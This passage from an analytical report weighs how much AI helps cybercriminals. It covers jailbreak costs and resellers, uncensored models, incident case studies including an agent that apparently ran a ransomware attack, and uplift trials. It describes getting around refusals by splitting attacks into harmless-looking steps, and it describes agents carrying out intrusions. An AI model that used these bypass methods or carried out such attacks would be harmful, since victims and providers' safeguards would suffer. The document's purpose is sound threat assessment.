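Guardrails also take more time from someone who uses a model constantly than from someone who needs it once. Suppose a new jailbreak takes two hours to find and lasts five days. Someone who wants a single program spends two hours finding one jailbreak, while someone who needs the model all month has to find six, which takes 12 hours, or $120 of work at $10 an hour. That could make a small fraud unprofitable, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

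Resellers can weaken this effect. If one seller spends the 12 hours and has 100 customers, that is about seven minutes per customer. But a reseller also sends many criminals' requests through a few accounts, so the provider may be able to cut them all off at once. ThreatDown is pessimistic about this because a dozen companies supply parts of Kriminal, and each sees only its own part. But the model provider sees the prompts, so it is better placed than a payment company to notice the same jailbreak in thousands of requests. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok's terms of use ban both jailbreaking and reselling its output, but that xAI had not said whether it had acted against Kriminal's accounts.

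The evidence also comes from different periods. The forum complaints mostly concern chatbots up to 2025, while the Talos logs include agents from 2026. A chatbot user who wants malware may have to ask for it fairly directly, whereas an agent carries out a long series of small actions, most of which system administrators and hired security testers perform every day. A provider that refused all these actions would lose many honest customers.

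Some criminal requests look harmless even to a careful human reviewer. For example, backup software and data theft both involve finding files and copying them to another computer. The difference is whose files they are, which the provider often can't tell from the request. Account monitoring can help because it tracks a user's behaviour over time, but even a guardrail that works well will miss such cases if it checks one message at a time.

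An assessor therefore shouldn't use a model's refusal rate to measure how much crime the refusals prevent. The rate records one refusal whether a beginner gives up or an attacker rephrases the request a minute later. A trial can distinguish these cases by recording what participants do after a refusal.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Guardrails on commercial models prevent less crime if people who meet a refusal can download something nearly as good. Suppose 100 beginners want to write a criminal tool, and 60 would succeed with a commercial model that had no guardrails. With guardrails in place, 40 of the 100 manage to jailbreak it and 24 of those succeed. The other 60 turn to an uncensored model, and the number who succeed depends on how good it is:

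| Success rate with the uncensored model | Successes with it | Total successes | Successes that guardrails prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no usable substitute) | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 30% | 18 | 42 | 18 |
| 50% | 30 | 54 | 6 |

The commercial model's guardrails are equally strong in every row. They prevent 36 successes if criminals have no substitute, but only six if the uncensored model is almost as good.

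Researchers have found plenty of uncensored models but few criminals discussing them. For their 2025 study of these models, Lin and colleagues searched three forums for more than 1,100 model names and collected 16,106 listings, only 32 of which were relevant. Twenty promoted applications built on uncensored models. In the other 12, experienced users recommended models or explained how to set up a free alternative to services such as WormGPT.

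More than 0.2 per cent of forum members may have used these models, because the search that found the 32 listings would have missed anyone who didn't name the model, and many readers can use one set of instructions. Still, the result fits other evidence that local models were a minority interest on the forums.

The number of uncensored models is a poor measure of the threat. About three-quarters of the 11,598 Lin and colleagues identified were compressed copies of other models, which leaves about 2,950 distinct models. Compression still matters because it lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and the copies answered almost as many harmful requests as the originals. Only 413 of the models were advertised as having offensive hacking skills, while 3,446 offered sexual or otherwise adult role-play.

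More recent counts have the same problem. According to SiliconANGLE, ThreatDown found 6,644 models openly labelled as uncensored in July 2026, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the number of models altered by one popular method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026. These counts do suggest that removing refusals has become much easier.

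In the 2025 study, removing refusals raised the share of harmful test requests that models answered from 13–21 per cent to 68–78 per cent, depending on the method. But it doesn't make a model more capable, and an answer may still contain code that doesn't work. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the mainstream model apparently behind Xanthorox.

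The gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. The International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and researchers told Axios in July 2026 that open-weight models were approaching the same level in cyber skills. This could matter a great deal for novices. The agent that solved the hacking exercises described earlier ran models from April 2026. If the estimate holds for hacking, models of similar ability should be free to download by about spring 2027, and better guardrails on closed models wouldn't prevent that.

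Many criminals will still lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, but a seller can run one for them and charge a subscription, as Nytheon AI's seller claims to do. For criminals, the main practical advantage of closed models over open ones is that someone else runs the hardware, and such a service would offer the same advantage with open models.

### Prices as a gauge of guardrail strength

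One proposal is to track the price of jailbroken services as a measure of how well guardrails work. Stronger guardrails should make sellers spend more time on jailbreaks and lose more accounts, and so charge more. The useful figure would be the premium, the price of the service minus the price of ordinary access to the same model.

The premium criminals pay for a jailbroken service over ordinary access would measure what they face outside the laboratory, but it could easily fall even as guardrails get stronger. Suppose ordinary access costs $20 a month and a jailbroken service costs $60, a premium of $40. The provider improves its guardrails, and the seller now needs to charge $100. Meanwhile, somebody starts offering an uncensored model of similar quality for $50. The jailbreak seller has to match that price or close, so the premium falls to $30 or disappears.

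Fraud is another problem, because a seller with no product can advertise any price. Services also bundle the jailbreak with other things, such as anonymous payment. Since the 2023 test found no clear relationship between price and quality, changes in the average advertised price may only reflect which sellers were active.

An assessor could avoid some of these problems by buying access to the same group of services every few months and giving them a fixed set of tasks. The price per completed task would be more informative than the subscription fee. The assessor could also record how often sellers fail to deliver, how long each service keeps working, and how soon after a new model's release a jailbroken version goes on sale. If guardrails were improving, that delay should get longer and services should break more often, whatever happened to advertised prices.

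Testers can also estimate the cost of a jailbreak directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. For two of them, the cost was "alarmingly low". This method measures the guardrails without the distortions of a criminal market. But a skilled tester may find a jailbreak that few criminals would, and once a seller has copied it, customers can pay much less than it cost to find. An assessor would learn most by tracking both the cost of finding a jailbreak and the price of buying one, since a high cost and a low price would suggest that resale is the weakness.

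## Judging from real attacks whether AI made the difference

Tests and price comparisons show what a jailbroken model could add to a crime, while reports of real attacks can show what models have added so far. But many of these reports show only that the attacker used AI, and an attacker may use a model for work they could have done or bought just as easily without it.

### Four questions for every incident

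An assessor can ask the same four questions about any reported attack:

1. Did the attacker use AI, and how good is the evidence?
2. Which steps of the crime did AI help with?
3. What could this offender have bought, or done unaided, instead?
4. Would the outcome have been different with that alternative?

A different outcome could mean that the attack would not have happened, or that it would have hit fewer victims, taken longer or earned less. DeBolt (2026), in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, similarly recommends asking where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. (DeBolt is president of Intel 471, the threat-intelligence company that sponsored the article.) This leaves out the third question, because a model may be cheaper than the attacker's own labour and still cost more than a kit.

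Even specialists can mistake research for a crime. A team at New York University built a prototype of AI-powered ransomware that doesn't work outside a laboratory, but security analysts mistook it for real malware, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

A classification from the security company Bitdefender is useful for the second question. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu sorts attacks into three groups: those in which a model writes the malware, those in which people build the tools and use AI to work faster, and those in which AI operates the intrusion itself, choosing commands and reading the results.

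The last question rarely has a certain answer, because nobody can rerun an attack without the AI. But an assessor can check what the same offender managed before using AI and what similar offenders manage without it. The assessor can also ask whether, without the model, the attack would have stopped at the step where it helped.

### A seller who could not write ransomware

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned someone who used Claude to build ransomware and offered the ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. The seller seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude.

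The evidence that AI was involved is strong, since Anthropic could read the seller's conversations with Claude. The seller's main alternatives were to hire a programmer or adapt leaked ransomware code. At the average wage of Conti's main team, a month of programming would have cost about $1,870, as much as five sales at the lowest price would bring in, and the seller would have had to pay before earning anything. A single sale could cover a subscription to Claude. So AI probably changed the outcome for the seller, who entered a trade that would otherwise have required skill or savings.

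The buyers' position was different, because other people were already selling kits like the one they got. In this case AI added another kit to the market instead of replacing it. How much extra crime resulted depends on how many buyers would otherwise have gone without a kit. If 50 people bought the ransomware and 45 of them would otherwise have bought a rival product, the seller equipped only five new offenders, who still had to break into a network. Anthropic could see the seller developing the product but not what customers did with it. To answer the fourth question, an assessor would need the number of sales and some buyers' accounts of what they had used before.

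*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) details Anthropic's analysis of 832 attackers' accounts that it had banned. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most were therefore getting help with code, and writing code is often not the limiting step in an attack. This pattern was changing slowly. Between the first and second halves of the year that ended in March 2026, requests to develop tools fell by 12 per cent, while requests for help finding user accounts on a network rose by 8.9 per cent.

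### What attackers' own logs reveal about skill

Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor save a log of each prompt on the user's computer, so some attackers leave records of their conversations with AI. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs that Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines. The attackers used AI to write malicious software, to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and to look for flaws in other people's software.

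The alternative to using a jailbroken model depends on the task. Criminals can rent a malware kit or hire staff to run a bigger operation, but serious software flaws are far more expensive. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes an extortion campaign in early 2021 by a gang called CL0P, which buys attack code for flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The code for that campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the gang probably earned tens of millions. A model that found such a flaw would replace a much more valuable purchase than a model that wrote a password stealer. However, companies pay rewards to people who report flaws, so some of the flaw-hunting in the logs may have been legal.

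The novices in the logs produced programs that technically worked, but they could do little to update or improve them, which is a serious handicap for anyone who has to keep malware hidden. Advanced users got much better results, but as the first section explained, that doesn't establish who gained more. If the same machines hold older projects, researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing what each person built before and after they started using AI.

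Anthropic's findings about skill seem to contradict those of Talos. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation (0.28 squared).

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A beginner who asks an agent to take over a network may score highly even if the attempt fails, whereas Talos looked at the quality of what people built. Guru and colleagues say their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The figure shows that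 Anthropic caught more people making worrying requests, but successful attacks could have grown by much more or much less.

### An agent that threw away the key

The strongest published claim about an AI-operated attack comes from Sysdig, a cloud-security company. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. It appears to be the attack Axios reported, although Sysdig describes a ransom note and no negotiation.

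The agent broke into an internet-facing server that had a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and used it to attack a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding Bitcoin.

Clark has good evidence that the attack used a model. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code, full of remarks in ordinary language about why each action was worth taking, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also responded to text planted on the target in a way that required understanding it. Only 31 seconds after a failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that corrected the specific cause. These observations are weaker evidence that nobody supervised the agent, since Sysdig couldn't see its instructions or who had written them.

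Criminals could already commit this kind of crime without AI. The attack on the database server relied on weaknesses that had been public since 2020 and 2021. Clark compares the ransom note with those from earlier campaigns against the same type of database. Those campaigns reused contact addresses across thousands of victims and, given that scale, were presumably automated too. Unlike a fixed script, an agent can work out why something failed and try another way.

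But the 31-second correction, the most impressive part of the attack, doesn't seem to have been necessary. It created an extra administrator account for the configuration service. The code that encrypted the records logged in directly to the database with its main administrator password, which the agent already had. Clark doesn't know where that password came from. If the operator had bought or stolen it beforehand, the agent played no part in getting the password, which was the attack's most important step.

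The agent also made mistakes that would have ruined a ransomware business. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which the model may have remembered. The address does work and has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may own it. If not, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent may therefore have caused a loss without earning its operator anything. Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware, but one attack with no confirmed payment can't establish that, especially when nobody knows how skilled the operator was.

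The operator soon came back with better tools. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a second attack through the same server, this time with a program built to encrypt trained AI models. The program's encryption method normally lets the attacker keep a working key. When the program failed to download, the agent tried six scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked. Sysdig estimates that retraining would cost a victim $75,000 to $500,000 per model.

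AI's contribution to the attack depends on who wrote the new program. If the operator bought it, AI only ran an ordinary criminal product, but if the model wrote it, AI also replaced the supplier. The planted text and the return to the same vulnerable server suggest that the server was a decoy for studying attackers, so the second attack may have had no real victim.

### Nine retries at a British school

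The attack Baciu investigated is less dramatic and may be closer to how working criminals use AI. In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into a UK school and then reached other schools in the same organisation. Apart from the ransomware and a few public tools, the attacker used programs that come with Windows. Attackers were doing this long before language models, because such programs attract less suspicion than malware.

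The timing of the commands suggested that a model was involved. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds they changed one small part, and 47 seconds after that they replaced the command with a version written for a different tool. A person can repeat a command in a few seconds but would normally need minutes to rewrite one, whereas a model takes about the same time to do either. Across nine retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change.

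New tasks came more slowly, with commands two to sixteen minutes apart before the retries began. Woollacott (2026) explains in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* that this would fit a person choosing the objectives while an agent carried them out and dealt with errors. The attacker also tried to reach the school's backup software in a way that contradicted the manual, which is a typical mistake for a model working from memory.

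None of this proves that an AI agent ran the attack. An experienced affiliate might keep alternative commands in a file, and pasting a long command takes no longer than pasting a short one. Some malware collects new instructions only at set intervals, which would make the delays similar whoever was typing. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, and Baciu accepts that a person may have run the attack by copying text to and from a chatbot, which would still count as using AI.

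Bitdefender could test its interpretation by measuring how often the same pattern of retries appears in attacks from before late 2022, when criminals had no suitable models. Suppose the pattern appears in 80 per cent of attacks involving a model, and an investigator initially puts the chance that an attacker used one at 50 per cent. Seeing the pattern would raise that chance to 94 per cent if it also appears in 5 per cent of the older attacks, but only to 71 per cent if it appears in a third of them.

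AI's contribution could have been tiny or substantial. The affiliate already had ransomware from 3AM, so the model could only have replaced labour. If it saved five minutes on each of the nine retries, it saved 45 minutes of work, worth about $8 at Conti's rates. But the affiliate also had to connect the schools' separate networks, a fiddly job that fails if one setting is wrong. Baciu thinks a model is well suited to this kind of work, but stresses that this is an interpretation. If the affiliate couldn't have done it without the model, AI turned an attack on one school into an attack on several. To choose between these estimates, an investigator would need to know whether the affiliate had connected networks like this before.

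### How 80 per cent of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Case studies take weeks and cover only one attack each, so it is tempting to rely on headline percentages instead. The best-known is from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. It states that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

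The paper counts 2,272 of 2,811 attacks as the work of "AI-enabled" groups. Once a group had that label, every attack it carried out counted, whether or not anyone had found AI in that attack. The figures for individual groups reveal another problem:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled? | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
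| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security company's page on one attack |
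| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's analysis of the group's AI use |

These ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's total for all recorded ransomware attacks that year. The total therefore seems to leave out every other group, and the widely quoted percentage is the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them committed. Elsewhere the paper describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make that percentage 100.

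The result also depends heavily on how a few groups are labelled. Without LockBit, the share falls to 52 per cent. FunkSec, the only group whose cited source is an analysis of its use of AI, accounts for less than 3 per cent.

Siegel and colleagues often treat a capability as a sign of AI when people or ordinary software could provide it. They cite REvil's practice of basing ransoms on victims' finances as an example of AI, though Conti paid staff to gather that kind of information. They even describe WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017, as AI-powered.

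Later accounts made the claim even stronger. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" all 2,272 attacks and that criminals were deploying agents that could run whole campaigns.

According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the claim "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that the paper, without evidence, labelled almost every major group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, said he laughed at the title. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that companies investigating break-ins still mostly found stolen logins and unpatched devices. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that MIT Sloan removed the paper and promised a revised version.

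### What the 84 per cent figure measures

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) reports that 84 per cent of surveyed victims had experienced a ransomware attack in which criminals exploited AI, whereas its headline presents the figure as a share of attacks. The survey was by Semperis, which sells software for protecting and restoring companies' login systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, gives the sample as 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack.

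The share of attacks that involved AI may be much lower than the share of victims that had such an attack, because 69 per cent of these organisations had suffered more than one attack in the previous year. Suppose that, of 100 victims, 69 had three attacks each and 31 had one, making 238 attacks. If 84 of the victims each had exactly one attack that involved AI, only 35 per cent of the attacks would have involved it.

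The bigger difficulty is that victims have little way of knowing whether an attacker used AI. They can see a ransom note or a suspicious email, but not how it was written. Bitdefender couldn't be certain whether AI was used after investigating a single attack in detail, so an employee filling in a questionnaire is unlikely to do better. People may now assume that AI wrote a phishing email because it is fluent, even though plenty of criminals can write well or hire someone who does.

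Another survey, Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), asked about the effect of AI, and 65 per cent of victims said that it had made the attack more effective. To answer accurately, they would have had to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. Proofpoint also sells defences, but Greenberg, in *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, quotes its chief strategy officer as saying that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though it had improved the attacks that lead to it.

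### Who sees which attacks

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, which is a reason to check their definitions but not to dismiss everything they publish. A claim deserves more trust when it goes against the company's commercial interest, as when Baciu lists what Bitdefender could not establish. Similarly, Sophos (2026) concludes from its own investigations that AI helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack is limited.

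AI companies can read what their own users ask for, but they can't follow someone who switches to another company's model or runs one on their own computer. They also can't see most crimes committed after the user has copied the code. Guru and colleagues' sample probably over-represents people who gave Claude long projects compared with those who asked it a few questions, since short exchanges contain less to classify.

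Investigators who rely on traces of AI use mostly find careless attackers. Suppose that 100 novices and 100 experts use AI equally, but 20 per cent of the novices and only 2 per cent of the experts leave evidence of it. Investigators will find 20 novices and two experts, and may conclude that AI is mainly a beginner's tool.

Traces of AI in code, such as helpful comments and tidy labels, can also wrongly suggest that the attacker used a model. The attacker may have copied the code from an innocent programmer who used one. As models write more ordinary software, these traces will become less useful for identifying criminals who use AI.

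### What ransomware totals can rule out

Counting all attacks avoids some of these problems because nobody has to decide which ones involved AI. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) reports that ransomware attacks rose by 8 per cent in 2025, to a record high. It also quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which found that intrusions run by people at keyboards still dominated.

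An 8 per cent rise is compatible with AI having had no effect or a moderate one. If attacks would otherwise have fallen by 10 per cent, perhaps because of arrests or better defences, AI could have increased them by 20 per cent (1.08 / 0.90 = 1.20). But AI could have doubled the number only if attacks would otherwise have fallen by 46 per cent. The total therefore makes a very large effect in 2025 unlikely, but it doesn't cover 2026, when the JadePuffer and 3AM attacks took place.

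The ten groups in the withdrawn MIT paper carried out 2,751 attacks in 2023 and 2,811 in 2024, an increase of 2 per cent. Even if all ten had adopted AI, their combined number of attacks barely changed. LockBit's attacks fell by 336 while RansomHub's rose by 431, so a large increase for one group may only reflect affiliates moving from another.

Victims have been paying less often while attacks have increased. *AI-Powered Ransomware* (DeGrazia, 2026) summarises figures from Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion. In 2025 victims paid less often, and the amounts jumped in the second quarter before falling again. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 59 per cent of victims paid in 2026, down from 78 and then 69 per cent in earlier surveys. If attacks rose by 8 per cent while the share of victims who paid fell from 69 to 59 per cent, criminals would receive about 8 per cent fewer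 payments.

A gang can earn less even if AI has made it better at breaking in, because its victims' behaviour also changes. CL0P has run the same kind of campaign five times, and Coveware finds that victims have become less willing to pay merely to keep stolen data private.

Attacks can seem more common when fewer victims pay, because many counts rely on the websites where gangs name victims who refuse. If 1,000 organisations are attacked and 69 per cent pay, up to 310 names may appear. If only 59 per cent pay, up to 410 may appear, an increase of 32 per cent from the same number of attacks.

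Criminals' income is also a poor measure of the damage they do. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that the average victim spent $1.7 million on recovery, excluding any ransom, up 11 per cent from the previous report. An agent that destroys data and never collects a ransom would add to recovery costs but not to ransom payments.

How attackers get in may be more informative than how many attacks there are. If models were giving ransomware gangs many new software flaws to exploit, the share of break-ins that use such flaws should be growing. Sophos (2026) found that it fell by 14 percentage points, to 18 per cent, while malicious email and phishing together made up half. The number of break-ins through software flaws could still have grown if email attacks grew faster. The survey was also published in 2026 and partly describes attacks from 2025, so repeating the comparison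 in 2027 would be a better test of the agents that became available this year.

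## Running a controlled trial of uplift

Researchers can set volunteers the same hacking task, giving some of them a model and others a different kind of help or none. This approximates rerunning a real attack without the AI, which nobody can do. If the model is assigned at random, the groups should be alike in skill and motivation on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

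### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned such a trial from RAND, a research organisation, to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave three attack chains to 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Each chain was a series of linked tasks that made up a complete attack, and the tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

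AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. (By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time.) Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

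AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. If that also happens outside the laboratory, chatbots would mainly increase the number of people who attempt cybercrime, and many of them would still get stuck later.

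Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those, or about a fifth of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much people gained from models whose guardrails were still working. A jailbroken model might have helped more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week trial of laboratory skills, avoided this problem by using models with their safety classifiers turned off. An assessor who wants to know what guardrails prevent could compare a group using the ordinary model with a group using the same model without refusals.

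### What a trial of 157 people can detect

"No significant uplift" can mean that AI had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. If half of RAND's participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. Suppose 20 per cent of the novices without AI and 38 per cent of those with it completed the easiest chain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. Those results would be compatible with AI having no effect and with it nearly tripling the success rate.

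Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. With 39 people in each group and a true gain of 18 points, the power is only about 43 per cent. Reaching the usual target of 80 per cent would take about 96 people per group. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 per cent with the same power would take around 1,530 per group.

Uplift trials are often small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

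The harder chains also showed a floor effect, because they were so difficult that nearly everyone failed whatever help they got. A model that got people from the first step of a ten-step chain to the ninth would score the same as a model that did nothing, because nobody would have completed the attack in either case. Even if none of 39 novices finished, the true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

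The speed figures have a different weakness, because they cover only people who finished. For example, without AI the ten strongest participants might finish in an average of three hours. With AI, the same ten might finish in two hours and ten weaker participants in five. The average would rise to 3.5 hours, so AI would appear to slow people down even though all twenty did better with it. A fairer comparison would track the percentage of each group that had finished after each hour, counting people who never finished as part of the group.

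### An agent on the same challenges

In June 2026, four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had solved all the same challenges. Running two Claude models from early 2026, it took less than an hour on each challenge and cost less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had struggled for up to eight hours with a chatbot's help. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

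The models in the retest were newer, and they also ran as agents instead of chatbots. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, because it didn't run the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) gives other evidence that the software around a model matters. It reports that only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, completed a break-in to a live network until testers added a cheap harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, which closed the gap between Mythos and the other models.

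The two RAND studies also measured different things. The trial recorded what ordinary people achieved with a chatbot, including those who asked poor questions or gave up, while the retest recorded what an agent could do when researchers ran it. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, though they accept that some non-technical people would find installing it daunting.

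That argument is plausible, but testing it requires a trial in which novices run the agent. People don't always get a model to do everything it can. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, but the models alone often did better still. This gap may disappear if the agent is simple enough, because the user has less to get wrong. A skilled user might do better than the agent alone.

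An agent's solo score also doesn't compare the agent with an attacker's best alternative. Sperisen and colleagues observe that "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's programs, used to depend on code prepared by someone more skilled, much of it for sale or free. The retest shows that an agent can now write such code on demand, but not how much better this is than buying it. The agent needed so little guidance that a new trial would probably find a large gain over web search for novices who got it running. The gain over tools and labour they could buy is much more uncertain.

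In the retest, one model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved time and money. Real attackers could do the same with a partly repaired network. In a trial, though, it would give later participants an unfair advantage, so the researchers need to rebuild the target for each person.

### Breaking a task into harmless-looking steps

Refusals matter less when each request looks harmless. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues took eight attacks that a novice might realistically attempt and split each into small steps that seemed innocent on their own. They tried the steps on ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused, although they identified the safety problem when asked about it separately. Most of the models produced complete, working code.

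The study then tested whether such code helped people. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. They also did better on seven of the eight tasks. If each task were a coin toss, they would do better on seven or more about 3.5 per cent of the time.

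A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated that a randomly chosen participant with the code would beat a randomly chosen one without it 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent. Che and colleagues reasonably attribute the uncertainty to the small number of tasks, but this also means the result is better evidence about these eight attacks than about novice hacking in general.

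The code appeared to help weaker participants most. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap with the top performers. Some of that improvement could be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one attempt are partly unlucky and tend to do better on another even without help. Randomising who got the code first would help distinguish the two effects.

Measuring completed steps helped this small study detect an effect that counting completed attacks might have missed. But an extra step has no criminal value if the attack still fails. The design also helped novices by dividing the tasks into steps that experts had checked. A beginner who doesn't know which steps an attack needs can't ask for them one at a time, although an AI agent may be able to work them out.

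### When competitors choose their own tools

Competitions offer far larger samples. Teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, attempted 36 hacking challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results for 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents with human oversight and 958 were human-only.

The apparent benefit depended on both the team's ability and the measure:

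| Measure | All or weaker teams | Strongest teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges solved, compared with human-only teams | 3.2 times as high (all teams) | 1.69 times as high (top 5%) |
| Speed, compared with human-only teams | 12.5% slower (weaker teams) | Three to four times as fast |

The strongest teams gained most in speed and output, but the advantage in challenges solved was smaller for them than for the whole field. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the best human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. For cybercrime, this could mean that AI lets capable attackers hit more victims and lets beginners attempt attacks they couldn't carry out before.

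IT Brief New Zealand reports that weaker AI teams often got stuck in unproductive loops. They may also look slow because AI let some teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

Teams chose for themselves whether to enter the contest with AI, so it wasn't a randomised trial, though Hack The Box describes it as the largest controlled comparison of its kind. Teams able to connect an agent to the contest may have been keener or more skilled to begin with. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the others. AI could have caused that gap, or many of the human-only teams may not have been competing seriously.

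Self-selection alone can make AI appear to provide uplift. In a hypothetical contest, serious teams solve 40 per cent of challenges and casual ones 10 per cent, whether or not they use AI. If 80 per cent of the AI teams are serious but only 30 per cent of the human-only teams are, the AI teams will solve 34 per cent of challenges and the human-only teams 19 per cent. AI would seem to multiply the success rate by 1.8. Comparing only the top 5 per cent of each group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and leaves only six AI teams.

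### Agents alone on simulated networks

AISI tests how far AI agents get without a human in cyber ranges, simulated networks that researchers can attack safely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On the company network, the best run by February 2026 reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole attack.

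Performance depended on the amount of computing as well as the model. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Raising the limit takes money but no skill, so a trial that gives participants a small usage allowance could miss uplift that a criminal could buy for a few more dollars.

The results have since improved rapidly:

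| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Company network, 32 steps | 1.7 steps on average with 10 million tokens |
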